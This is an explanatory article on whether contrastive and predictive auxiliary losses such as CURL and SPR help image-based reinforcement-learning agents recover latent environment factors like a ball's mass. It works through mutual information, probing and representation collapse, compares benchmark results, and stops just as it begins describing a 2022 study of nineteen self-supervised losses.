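# Do contrastive and predictive auxiliary losses help reinforcement-learning agents recover latent environment factors?

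## What it means for an agent to recover environment factors

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. Many agents observe only images, such as a video game screen or the view from a robot's camera. Learning from images is slow, partly because the reward measures how good an action was but doesn't show which action would have been better. Researchers therefore often train the image-processing part of the agent on an auxiliary loss as well, a second objective that needs neither rewards nor human labels. Two well-known methods are CURL, which trains a network to match two random crops of the same image, and SPR, which trains a network to predict its own later outputs.

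Agents trained with a contrastive or predictive auxiliary loss often learn faster, and some cope better with changes in their environment. The usual explanation is that the loss helps the agent represent the environment's underlying variables, such as the position, velocity, mass or friction of objects. A higher score does not establish this, because the explanation is about what happens inside the network. The explanation is also vague, since "representing" or "recovering" a variable can mean at least four different things.

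### A ball, some sand and a goal

*The Sandbox Environment for Generalizable Agent Research (SEGAR)* (Hjelm, Mazoure and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator in which an agent pushes a ball across a flat arena towards a goal, with patches of sand in the way. The state is the full description of the arena at one moment. Each variable in the state is a factor, such as the ball's position, velocity, radius and mass, the location of the goal, or the friction of the sand. An observation function turns the state into pixels and may omit some factors. Suppose it draws the ball's position but not its mass, so that a light ball and a heavy one look identical.

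Mass still affects how far the ball rolls. In this simulator, sand slows a ball at the rate μg/m, where μ is the friction coefficient, g is gravity and m is the mass. The simulated friction force does not grow with the ball's weight, so mass does not cancel out as it does in textbook sliding friction. If μg is 1, a ball of mass 1 that enters the sand at speed 2 stops after 2 units of distance, while a ball of mass 2 rolls for 4. If the goal is 3 units into the sand, a push that gets the heavy ball to the goal leaves the light one short.

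The agent never receives the state. It receives observations, and a neural network called the encoder turns the recent ones into a vector. Botteghi, Poel and Brune (2022), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

zₜ = φ(oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …, oₜ₋ₙ),

where φ is the encoder, the o's are observations and zₜ is the representation. A policy network reads zₜ and outputs an action. The auxiliary loss adjusts the weights of φ during training and plays no part when the agent acts.

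The encoder needs several observations because one image may not determine the state. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice and stacks three consecutive colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, 63,504 numbers in all. For the ball, one frame gives the position, two give an average velocity, and three frames on sand give the mass. Entering at speed 2, the heavy ball is at positions 0, 1.75 and 3 at successive time steps, so it covers 1.75 and then 1.25. The drop of 0.5 equals μg/m, so the mass must be 2. The light ball covers 1.5 and then 0.5, a drop of 1.

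This works only if μ is the same everywhere. If the sand varies from patch to patch, the three frames determine only the ratio μ/m. On a smooth floor, the ball keeps its speed whatever its mass, so the agent can't infer the mass from watching it roll freely, however many frames it sees. Whether the observations contain enough information to recover a hidden factor therefore depends on what the agent has been doing.

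### Information that is present

In the weakest sense, an encoder recovers a factor if its output carries information about that factor. The standard measure is mutual information. Write H(F) for the entropy of a factor F, meaning the uncertainty about its value in bits, and H(F|Z) for the average uncertainty that remains once one knows the representation Z. The definition, which Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) apply to control in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, is

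I(F; Z) = H(F) − H(F|Z).

If half of all balls have mass 1 and half have mass 2, then H(F) is one bit. Three frames of the ball slowing on familiar sand are enough to remove this uncertainty, which the first frame of an episode leaves unchanged.

A short argument puts a ceiling on what any encoder can hold. Let O be the history of observations. The representation depends on the factor only through O, and the chain rule for information splits the joint quantity in two ways:

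I(F; O, Z) = I(F; O) + I(F; Z|O) = I(F; Z) + I(F; O|Z).

The representation Z is a function of the observations O, so I(F; Z|O) is zero. Since I(F; O|Z) cannot be negative, it follows that I(F; Z) ≤ I(F; O), which is the data-processing inequality. An auxiliary loss therefore cannot put more information about the mass into the representation than the observations contain. It can only keep the encoder from discarding information or change how the encoder stores it.

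This limit also applies to self-prediction. It trains the encoder against later observations, which may well reveal the mass, but when the agent acts, the encoder receives only past and present frames. A loss can raise the limit only by changing the policy, because a different policy gathers different observations. For example, an agent that starts rolling balls over sand sooner gets evidence about mass that a less exploratory agent never gets. A fair comparison of two encoders must therefore give both the same images.

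An experiment in *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) shows how easily an auxiliary loss can get credit for information that the observations supplied. The agents had to track a hidden state, which an extra input channel revealed with some probability at each step. The auxiliary loss trained them to predict the channel's next symbol. The paper's "probe gap" measures how well a small model can recover the hidden state from the agent's internal representations. On one task, the gap was 0.14 when the channel was pure noise. When the channel revealed the state one time in ten, the gap was 0.47 with the loss and 0.38 without it, so most of the increase came from the better observations. These figures are averages over five training runs on a single task, and the exact split may differ on other tasks.

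It is also very easy for a representation to contain information about a factor. The raw pixels already contain all the information that any representation of them can. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about language. A code that assigns every sentence its own arbitrary integer has exactly as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as a large language model's representation. Numbering every possible stack of frames would "recover" the ball's mass in the same trivial sense. If auxiliary losses help agents by improving representations, the improvement must usually lie in something other than whether the information is present.

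### Information that a simple reader can extract

That something else is ease of reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a reader of limited power. One first fixes a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules open to the reader. Each rule f turns an input x into a probability distribution over the target Y, and the family must always let the reader ignore the input. The uncertainty left to such a reader is the smallest average surprise that any rule in the family achieves:

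H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)].

Usable information is the reduction that the input brings, compared with having no input (∅):

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, this measure is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, it is the variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of that variance that a linear regression explains.

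Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing data can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted text, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, even though an ordinary reader can't extract it. Decrypting the text adds no Shannon information but makes much more of the information usable. An auxiliary loss could similarly make information about environment factors in pixels easier for an agent to use.

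A probe estimates the usable information about a factor in a representation. The experimenter freezes the encoder and records its outputs together with the factor's true values, then trains a small model on part of this data to predict the factor from the outputs and tests it on the rest. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates.

A small example shows how much the choice of probe matters. Suppose a and b are independent fair bits, where a represents whether the ball is in the left or right half of the arena and b represents whether it is light or heavy. An encoder stores them as the pair (a, a XOR b), where a XOR b is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they agree.

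| a | b | Stored code | Small network's output | Best linear prediction of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |

The code holds the full bit of information about b. The network in the fourth column is the one that *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow and colleagues, uses to compute XOR. With c₁ and c₂ for the two stored numbers, it outputs

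max(0, c₁ + c₂) − 2 · max(0, c₁ + c₂ − 1).

The XOR of the two stored numbers, a and (a XOR b), is b, so a network with two hidden units can compute b without error. Linear regression cannot recover b, because each stored number is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the ball is light or heavy, and so neither is correlated with b. The best weights are therefore zero, the prediction is always 0.5, and R² is zero.

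If a linear probe fails to recover the mass, the representation may still encode it, and the policy may still be able to use it, since policy networks usually have hidden layers of their own. A probe can also be too powerful. *Representation in large language models* (2025) warns that a probe more complex than the network under study may learn a function that the network could not, in which case the probe's success reflects its own capacity.

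Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, doubted that anyone had precisely defined ease of extraction. Counting a probe's layers doesn't measure it, they noted, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function on the unit cube if it is wide enough. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial solution, which is to train probes of increasing capacity and plot error against capacity. It calls a representation "explicit" if the weakest probe already reaches the lowest error. In reinforcement learning, the policy network is a natural reference point, so a probe of roughly the same capacity seems the most informative.

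### A coordinate of its own, and use by the policy

Some researchers want the factors to be not only easy to decode but also disentangled, with each coordinate of the representation corresponding to one factor. Suppose an encoder stores a ball's position x and velocity v as the two numbers x + v and x − v. A linear probe recovers both factors exactly, from half the sum and half the difference of these numbers, but each number mixes the two factors. Eastwood and colleagues score each coordinate as one minus the entropy of its importance across the factors, with the entropy scaled to run from 0 to 1. Here each coordinate is equally important for x and v, so the entropy is 1 and the score is 0, the lowest possible. Theorems on linear identifiability guarantee recovery up to a mixture of this sort.

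The mixing may not hurt the agent, because the first layer of a policy network already forms weighted sums of its inputs and can undo the mixture without extra computation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, lists among its open questions how disentangled representations would improve performance.

Baker and colleagues also stress that an internal state can hold goal-relevant information in an easily decodable format and still have no effect on behaviour. If the encoder devotes one coordinate to the ball's mass but the policy network gives that coordinate a weight of zero, a probe could decode the mass, yet the agent would push light and heavy balls identically. Decoding cannot show whether the agent uses the information, because use is causal. Testing for it requires changing the coordinate and checking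 whether the action changes.

So a factor can be present without being easy to read, easy to read without having its own coordinate, and in its own coordinate without affecting any action. But a policy can also use a factor that is neither easy to read nor in its own coordinate, because use requires only that the factor be present. For example, a policy with a hidden layer could act perfectly well on bit b in the XOR code, where no linear probe would find it and no coordinate belongs to it.

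Not every factor is worth recovering. Rakelly and colleagues call a representation sufficient for the optimal policy if any two states it doesn't distinguish have the same optimal action. An encoder can drop the texture of the arena walls and remain sufficient, but it must keep the mass in the sand, where the optimal action depends on it. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, go further and treat surplus information as a drawback because it can slow learning.

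### The question and the evidence

Hjelm and colleagues asked whether the popular self-supervised losses improve how well an agent captures the latent factors. A testable version of this question compares two agents that differ only in the auxiliary loss, with both encoders given the same observations. If the loss helps the agent by capturing these factors better, two things must be true. First, the representation must contain more information about the factors on which the best action depends, in a form that a probe about as powerful as the policy network can use. Second, the policy must act on that information, and this must account for the faster learning or better generalisation.

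Several kinds of evidence bear on it:

- Scores on standard benchmarks measure how much faster agents learn with the loss, which is the effect that needs explaining.
- Scores in changed environments, with a new background or heavier objects, can suggest which factors an agent's behaviour depends on.
- Probes on trained agents, in simulators that expose the true state, measure presence and ease of reading.
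- Experiments with hidden factors such as the ball's mass test whether a loss makes the encoder combine frames.
- Proofs establish when the best possible solution to a loss recovers the latent variables, and which factors it may discard.
- Interventions on the representation test whether the policy uses what a probe can find there.

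## How the contrastive and predictive losses work

Researchers attach these auxiliary losses to an agent in much the same way, but the losses differ in what they train the encoder to match or predict. This difference largely determines which factors the encoder tends to capture.

### One encoder, two losses

During training, the agent minimises a weighted sum,

L_total = L_RL + λ · L_aux,

where L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss, L_aux is the auxiliary loss and λ is a fixed weight. In many agents, L_RL trains a network Q that reads the representation zₜ and estimates the total future reward of each possible action. Its basic form is

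L_RL = (Q(zₜ, aₜ) − [rₜ + γ · maxₐ Q(zₜ₊₁, a)])²,

where aₜ is the agent's action, rₜ is the reward that followed and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. The estimate for the present step should equal the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step.

The training algorithm computes a gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight in the network, and adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. Both losses depend on the encoder, so the algorithm updates the encoder's weights using the sum of the two gradients. Layers outside the encoder usually learn from only one of the losses.

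Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) gave an early general version of this approach in *Loss is its own Reward*. They argued that rewards can be rare and late, whereas a self-supervised loss supplies a gradient at every step. Each of their auxiliary losses had its own small decoder on top of a shared encoder, and they discarded the decoders after pre-training. The decoders didn't need to model the environment accurately, because their purpose was to send useful gradients into the encoder. Echchahed and Castro use "auxiliary task" only for losses that need extra prediction layers like these, and "auxiliary loss" for anything that an agent optimises alongside its main objective.

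Agents that control simulated robots often have two networks on top of the encoder, a critic (the Q network above) and an actor that chooses actions. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* that such an agent learned better when they stopped the actor's gradient from reaching the encoder. The actor is trained to choose actions that the critic values highly, and the critic uses the same encoder, so if the actor could change the encoder, it would also change the critic's values. With that gradient blocked, the critic and the auxiliary loss shape the encoder's features, and the actor has no direct influence on them.

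The trained encoder is a compromise between the reinforcement-learning loss and the auxiliary loss, and it may minimize neither. The auxiliary loss therefore only partly determines what the encoder learns, and the encoder may still keep a factor that the auxiliary loss ignores if the reward depends on that factor.

### CURL: matching two crops of the same moment

Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, train the encoder to recognise that two differently cropped images show the same moment. One training step runs as follows:

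1. Draw a batch of N frame stacks at random from the replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experience. For simulated robots, a stack is three colour frames and N is 512. For Atari video games, it is four greyscale frames and N is 32.
2. Cut two random crops of 84 by 84 pixels from each stack, whose frames measure 100 by 100. Within one crop, use the same coordinates for every frame.
3. Pass one crop through the agent's own encoder to get a vector q, the query. Pass the other through a second encoder to get a vector k, the key.
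4. Score every query against every key in the batch with the bilinear product qᵀWk, where W is a learned matrix.
5. Compute the contrastive loss, and use its gradient to update W and the agent's encoder. A stop-gradient keeps it out of the key encoder.
6. Move the key encoder's weights θ_k a little towards those of the agent's encoder, θ_q, by the rule θ_k ← m·θ_k + (1 − m)·θ_q.

When m is 0.95, a typical value, the key encoder is roughly an average of the agent's encoder over the last 20 updates. The shared crop coordinates in step 2 preserve motion. If each frame had its own crop, a ball's apparent movement between frames would combine its real movement with random shifts of up to about 16 pixels. CURL gives the contrastive loss and the reinforcement-learning loss equal weight, except in four Atari games, where the contrastive loss has a weight of 0.05.

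The contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For one query with matching key k₊ among N candidates, it is

L = −ln [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σᵢ exp(qᵀWkᵢ) ],

where the sum runs over all N keys, including the matching one. The fraction is the probability that a classifier with these scores assigns to the right key. The N − 1 other keys are the negatives, and they come from the other stacks in the batch.

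Suppose there are four candidates, and the matching key scores 2 while the three negatives score 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1, 1 and 1, so the matching key gets probability 7.39/10.39, or 0.71, and the loss is −ln 0.71, about 0.34. If all four scores were equal, the probability would be one in four and the loss would be ln 4, about 1.39. The gradient at the original scores is such that the loss falls at a rate of 0.29 as the matching score rises, and at a rate of 0.10 as any one of the negative scores falls. Each update therefore raises the score between two crops of the same stack and lowers the scores between crops of different stacks.

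### What InfoNCE has to do with information

Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that the average loss gives a lower bound on mutual information:

I(X; Y) ≥ ln N − L.

In CURL, X and Y are the two crops. If the average loss over many batches were 0.34 with four candidates, the crops would share at least 1.39 − 0.34, or about 1.05, nats of information. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The original derivation of this bound used an approximation, and Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) gave the first exact proof in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. The proof assumes that the negatives are independent random samples. If they are not, the estimate can be above or below the true value, as *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) points out.

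The bound can never exceed ln N. Dividing the fraction in the loss through by its numerator gives

L = ln [1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − s₊)],

where s₊ is the matching score and the sum runs over the negatives. Every exponential is positive, so L is above zero and ln N − L is below ln N. The reason is the same as for a multiple-choice test, where a perfect answer to a question with four options conveys at most two bits, however much the candidate knows. CURL's batches of 512 and 32 cap the bound at 9 and 5 bits.

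Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that the bound is too low even when the true mutual information does not exceed this cap. If the true value is 2 bits, the bound can reach at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64. They conclude that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information and give a much more accurate corrected version, but it did not produce more useful representations. In their account, contrastive learning works because it trains the scores to estimate a density ratio, p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y)), which measures how much more often two views occur together than they would by chance.

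In practice, the cap means that InfoNCE rewards an encoder less for recording an environment factor when it can already tell the candidates apart by other means. Suppose an encoder already sorts frame stacks into 1,000 equally common groups, for instance by the ball's position, and the batch holds 32 stacks. It can confuse two stacks only when they fall into the same group, which is rare, so its lowest possible average loss is about 0.021 nats. If it also recorded whether the ball was moving left or right, that loss would fall to about 0.011. The same extra bit would lower the loss of an encoder with only four groups by about 0.6 nats. Reaching the exact minimum would still require encoding every shared distinction, but the gradient towards the last ones is very weak.

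CURL's matching pairs are always two crops of the same stack of three or four frames. Its loss never involves the next observation or the agent's action, and Srinivas and colleagues avoided predicting the future to keep the method simple. The only dynamics in the loss are therefore those visible within the stack. If two stacks end with the ball in the same place but moving at different speeds, their earlier frames differ, so velocity can help the encoder match crops. But the encoder can do just as well by comparing the ball's positions directly. Working out from those positions how quickly the ball is slowing, and hence its mass, does not help, because the loss does not depend on what the ball does next.

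### SPR: predicting later representations

*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020) presents SPR, a method whose loss tests the agent's predictions of what happens next. SPR takes an observation oₜ, the next five observations and the five actions in between from the replay buffer. When it uses augmentation, it alters each observation independently with a small random shift and a change of colour or brightness.

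The agent's encoder turns oₜ into zₜ. A transition model h, itself a small convolutional network, takes this representation and the action aₜ and outputs a prediction of the next representation. It then applies the same step to its own output:

ẑₜ₊₁ = h(zₜ, aₜ), ẑₜ₊₂ = h(ẑₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁), and so on up to ẑₜ₊₅.

The five later observations serve only to produce targets. A target encoder, which is a copy of the agent's encoder with its own weights, turns each of them into a representation. Further layers project predictions and targets to shorter vectors, and one more linear layer maps the projected prediction onto the projected target. With ŷₜ₊ₖ for the final prediction and ỹₜ₊ₖ for the target, the loss is

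L_SPR = −Σₖ (ŷₜ₊ₖ · ỹₜ₊ₖ) / (‖ŷₜ₊ₖ‖ ‖ỹₜ₊ₖ‖), for k = 1 to 5.

Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Perfect prediction therefore gives a loss of −5. SPR adds this loss to the reinforcement-learning loss with a weight λ of 2. It uses no negative examples and does not predict pixels.

The gradient of a prediction five steps ahead flows back through five applications of h into the encoder. For example, if two balls with masses of 1 and 2 start at the same spot on the same sand, both moving at speed 1, and μg equals 1, the lighter ball will stop after half a unit of distance and the heavier one after a whole unit. If the target representations record position, a transition model can predict both outcomes correctly only if zₜ distinguishes the balls. The encoder can distinguish them because the earlier frames in the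 stack show how fast each ball has been slowing, and doing so lowers the loss. The actions matter for a similar reason. Pushes to the left and right lead to different targets, and the model can predict either one only if zₜ contains what determines the effect of the push.

SPR's auxiliary loss also trains part of the Q network, which evaluates actions, because the projection layer is that network's first layer. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the projection helps, since the convolutional encoder has only about 80,000 of the agent's three to four million parameters. When the agent acts, it uses this shared layer but not the transition model, the target encoder or the final linear layer.

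### Collapse

The example of the two balls assumed that the targets record position, but SPR's loss does not require this, because the targets are outputs of a copy of the encoder. Suppose the encoder gives every observation the same vector and the transition model always returns that vector. Every cosine is then 1 and the loss is −5, its lowest possible value, although the representation contains no information. This failure, in which the encoder maps all observations to the same or nearly the same representation, is called collapse. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (2020) avoids forward prediction between representations for this reason, noting that an all-zero feature would solve the prediction task.

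Collapse can also be partial. An encoder that tracked only a countdown clock in the corner of the screen could predict its own future outputs almost perfectly while ignoring the ball.

Contrastive losses rule out complete collapse through their negatives. If all keys are identical, all scores are equal, and InfoNCE stays at ln N, the value for blind guessing. Rakelly and colleagues analyse an objective that makes the difference clear:

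I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ) = H(Zₜ₊₁) − H(Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ, Aₜ).

Self-prediction reduces the remaining uncertainty, the second term on the right, but a constant representation makes that term zero. The first term is high only if representations vary across observations. Negative examples reward this variation, and SPR's loss has no term that does so. Rakelly and colleagues prove that maximising the whole expression keeps enough information for optimal control, but their proof does not cover a loss that contains only the prediction term.

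SPR instead restricts where the gradient can go. Suppose a representation is a single number, the model predicts 1.0, and the target is 1.4. Training can reduce the error by raising the prediction or lowering the target, and if the gradient flows through both, training does both at once. Lowering the target doesn't improve the prediction; it only shrinks the differences between observations that the model can't yet predict, and over many updates this can erase them. SPR therefore uses a stop-gradient, which treats the target as a fixed number so that only the prediction moves.

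A slowly changing target encoder also makes the targets steadier. Its weights are a moving average of the current encoder's weights, as in CURL, with the update θ_target ← τ·θ_target + (1 − τ)·θ. Without augmentation, SPR sets τ to 0.99, which averages over roughly the last 100 updates. With augmentation, SPR sets τ to 0, so the target encoder is a copy of the current encoder and differs only in the stop-gradient.

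Both devices remove the direct pull towards the constant solution, but that solution still exists and would still score −5. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the reinforcement-learning loss also helps, because an agent with a constant representation cannot distinguish promising situations from hopeless ones. This would explain, they suggest, why τ = 0 works in SPR but reportedly fails in BYOL, a similar method for learning from images without rewards. They did not test the explanation directly.

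Cosine similarity also matters because it ignores the length of the representations. With an ordinary squared error, halving the length of every representation cuts the loss to a quarter without making any prediction more accurate. DeepMDP, an earlier method, combined a squared error with targets that let the gradient through, and it needed an additional image-reconstruction loss to keep its representations from collapsing.

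### Contrast across time

A contrastive loss can include dynamics if its matching pairs come from different moments. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC), the method for which van den Oord and colleagues designed InfoNCE, works this way. An encoder turns each observation into zₜ, and a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, summarises the history in a context vector cₜ. The score for an observation k steps later is

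fₖ(oₜ₊ₖ, cₜ) = exp(zₜ₊ₖᵀ Wₖ cₜ),

with a separate matrix Wₖ for each k. InfoNCE then trains the network to pick the true later observation out of a set of candidates. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, van den Oord and colleagues added this loss to an agent with a recurrent memory and predicted up to 30 steps ahead.

They argue that looking far ahead helps because neighbouring observations share a lot of local detail, while distant ones share mainly what changes slowly or governs the whole sequence. A ball's mass is one example, since it stays fixed and affects every later roll across sand. The colour of the arena walls also stays fixed within an episode, so if it varies between episodes and the negatives come from other episodes, the encoder can pick out the right future by colour alone.

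One of their experiments, on recorded speech, suggests that this shortcut is real. They measured how accurately a linear probe could use the context vector to identify the speech sound being uttered. Accuracy was 64.6% when the negatives came from a mixture of speakers and could include the current recording. It fell to 57.3% when they excluded the current recording, probably because the speaker's voice was then often enough to identify the matching example. When all the negatives came from the same speaker, accuracy was 64.6% even with the current recording excluded. The speaker's voice corresponds to the wall colour, and what a model learns from a contrastive loss depends on what the negatives have in common with the matching example.

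Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, contrast consecutive frames patch by patch. Their method, ST-DIM, has two losses. One matches the representation of a whole frame with each local patch of the next frame. The other matches each patch with the patch at the same position one step later:

L_local = −Σ_{m,n} ln [ exp(f_{m,n}(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)) / Σ_{x*} exp(f_{m,n}(xₜ, x*)) ],

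where f_{m,n} is the bilinear score for the patches at position (m, n), and x* runs over the true next frame and other frames from the batch. Each patch feature depends on about a sixteenth of the image. A single loss over whole frames could be almost fully satisfied by one conspicuous object, as in the example with 1,000 groups. With a separate loss for every position, the encoder also has to register the small ball in the corner. Anand and colleagues want the representation to capture everything that changes over time, including enemies and missiles that the agent doesn't control. They designed ST-DIM to learn representations from recorded play, without a reinforcement-learning loss.

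The scoring rules in CPC and ST-DIM don't take the agent's actions as input, and Rakelly and colleagues prove that an objective of this kind can discard information the agent needs to choose the best action. For example, a light might switch on or off at random at every step and show whether the agent's left and right controls are swapped. If the agent presses left and right equally often, it is equally likely to end up on either side whether the light is on or off. The light doesn't help predict the next frame, so the loss gives the encoder no incentive to record it, even though the best action depends on it. When the model also receives the action, as in SPR, the action and the light together determine where the agent goes, so recording the light improves the prediction.

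### Redrawing the image and inferring the action

Image reconstruction is the older alternative to these losses. A decoder network tries to redraw the observation from the representation. In the version that Yarats and colleagues use, the quantity to minimise is

L_rec = −ln p(oₜ | zₜ) + λ_z‖zₜ‖² + λ_ψ‖ψ‖²,

where p is the probability that the decoder assigns to the true image, ψ stands for the decoder's weights, and the last two terms keep the representation and the weights small. If the decoder assumes Gaussian noise of fixed size in the pixels, the first term amounts to the squared pixel error. A constant representation would redraw every observation as the same average image, so this loss penalises complete collapse.

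A reconstruction loss also weights factors by the number of pixels they affect. A ball of 4 by 4 pixels covers 0.2% of an 84-by-84 frame, so leaving it out of the encoding increases the loss very little. Leaving out a textured background that changes between observations can increase the loss far more, even if the background has no bearing on the task. Anand and colleagues say they avoid reconstruction because of this tendency to capture pixel-level detail.

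Inverse dynamics works from the opposite direction. A small network g sees the representations before and after a step and infers the action in between:

L_inv = ℓ(aₜ, g(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)),

where ℓ measures the error of the inferred action. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used this loss in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* to learn features for an agent that seeks out situations it predicts badly. With pixels as features, such an agent might stare for ever at leaves moving in a breeze. Inverse dynamics gives the encoder no reason to record the leaves, since they reveal nothing about the agent's actions.

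The ball's mass, by contrast, can help in inferring the push, because the same change in speed may come from a weak push on a light ball or a strong push on a heavy one. The goal's position adds nothing once the two observations determine the push, so the encoder may drop it even though the reward depends on it. Rakelly and colleagues prove that inverse dynamics can fail in this way, and that also training the representation to predict the immediate reward does not always fix the problem.

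### What each loss rewards

The table describes each loss on its own, without the reinforcement-learning loss, which may restore a factor that the auxiliary loss lets go.

| Loss | What the network learns to do | What the encoder gains by keeping | What the encoder can drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURL | Match two crops of one frame stack | Whatever distinguishes this stack from others in the batch, including motion visible within it | Effects of actions, later consequences, and details that other features make unnecessary for matching |
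| CPC | Pick out the true later observation | Whatever the history and the future share, especially slow or constant features, relevant or not | Brief details, and factors that matter only in combination with the action |
| ST-DIM | Match patches across consecutive frames | Visible features in each part of the image that carry over to the next frame but vary across the batch | Background common to all frames, and factors that matter only in combination with the action |
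| SPR | Predict its own next five representations from the actions | Factors that determine how the encoded features will change | Unpredictable features, and any feature that also disappears from the targets |
| Reconstruction | Redraw the observation | Anything that affects many pixels, relevant or not | Small objects, and hidden factors that it doesn't need for redrawing the current frames |
| Inverse dynamics | Infer the action between two observations | What actions change, and what is needed to interpret the change | Whatever reveals nothing about the action, even if the reward depends on it |

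## Evidence from learning speed on standard benchmarks

Early papers on auxiliary losses compared agents' scores after a fixed amount of experience. They found large gains, but some of those gains came from random changes to the images rather than from the loss.

### The early results

Van den Oord and colleagues added the CPC loss to A2C, an actor-critic agent that learns from each batch of experience and then discards it. They trained it on five tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments. The agents with and without the loss had the same encoder and recurrent memory, and the loss added only the linear layers that make its predictions. After a billion frames, the loss had clearly improved performance on four tasks but made no difference on the fifth, a game of laser tag against three opponents. The researchers suspect that this task requires only reactions to the current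 view and no memory. If so, the result fits the idea that a contrastive loss across time helps an agent combine frames, but a single task is weak evidence.

Later work focused on learning from very little experience. Srinivas and colleagues tested CURL on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks with a maximum score of 1,000. Their base agent was soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) reprints their scores after 100,000 steps and adds new runs of SAC without an auxiliary loss. Yarats and colleagues designed the reconstruction agent in the table.

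| Task | SAC alone | SAC with reconstruction | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 128 | 267 | 299 |
| Reacher, easy | 277 | 274 | 538 |
| Walker, walk | 127 | 394 | 403 |
| Finger, spin | 160 | 740 | 767 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 243 | 311 | 582 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 100 | 391 | 769 |
| Average | 173 | 396 | 560 |

CURL's average is more than three times that of SAC alone. Its lead over reconstruction differs from task to task, and on the walker and finger tasks it is smaller than the variation between runs.

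On Atari video games, CURL's advantage was much smaller. The usual measure there is the human-normalised score,

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

which is 0 for random play and 1 for a human tester. After 100,000 steps on each of 26 games, CURL's mean was 0.381, against 0.285 for Efficient Rainbow, the agent to which Srinivas and colleagues added the loss. The medians were almost equal, at 0.175 and 0.161, so a minority of games produced most of the gain in the mean.

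SPR did better in the same test, where an agent takes 100,000 steps and sees 400,000 frames. That is a little under two hours of play, roughly the practice time the human testers had. Schwarzer and colleagues report that SPR's average score over ten training runs exceeded the human score on 7 of the 26 games. Its median score across games was 55% above the previous best, and its mean 59% above. They also tested SPR on 19 DeepMind Control tasks and report substantial improvements.

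### The augmentation confound

CURL added both a contrastive loss and random crops to the agent. For the simulated robots, it used the crops in the reinforcement-learning loss as well as the contrastive loss. SAC+AE, the reconstruction agent in the table, originally trained on unaltered images, so part of CURL's lead could come from the crops.

Two methods soon showed how much augmentation could do without an auxiliary loss. RAD applies a random crop or shift to each image before the agent learns from it and changes nothing else. DrQ makes two altered copies, o′ and o″, of each observation and averages the value estimates:

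Q(o, a) = ½ [Q(φ(o′), a) + Q(φ(o″), a)].

Both methods train the agent to give nearly the same value to an image and a slightly shifted copy of it, which plausibly makes it harder for the network to memorise the few images it has seen. CURL's contrastive loss also pulls together the representations of two crops of the same image, so its effect overlaps with that of augmentation. Measuring what the loss adds requires comparing CURL with an agent that trains on the same crops without the loss.

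The Atari scores already gave a reason to doubt the benefit of CURL's contrastive loss. DrQ's median score was 0.268, well above CURL's 0.175, although its mean of 0.357 was slightly lower than CURL's. However, these scores compare whole agents, which differ in more than the loss.

SPR's results are harder to explain this way. Schwarzer and colleagues ran SPR without augmentation, and it still beat earlier methods that used augmentation. An unusually strong base agent doesn't seem to be the reason either. Without SPR or augmentation, their base agent had a high average on one measure, but they attribute this largely to a single game, Private Eye, and say the agent would otherwise be comparable to Efficient Rainbow.

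### Nineteen losses against plain augmentation

Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, made the controlled comparison on a large scale. They attached different self-supervised losses to the same SAC agent and gave every version augmented images. The losses came from four families:

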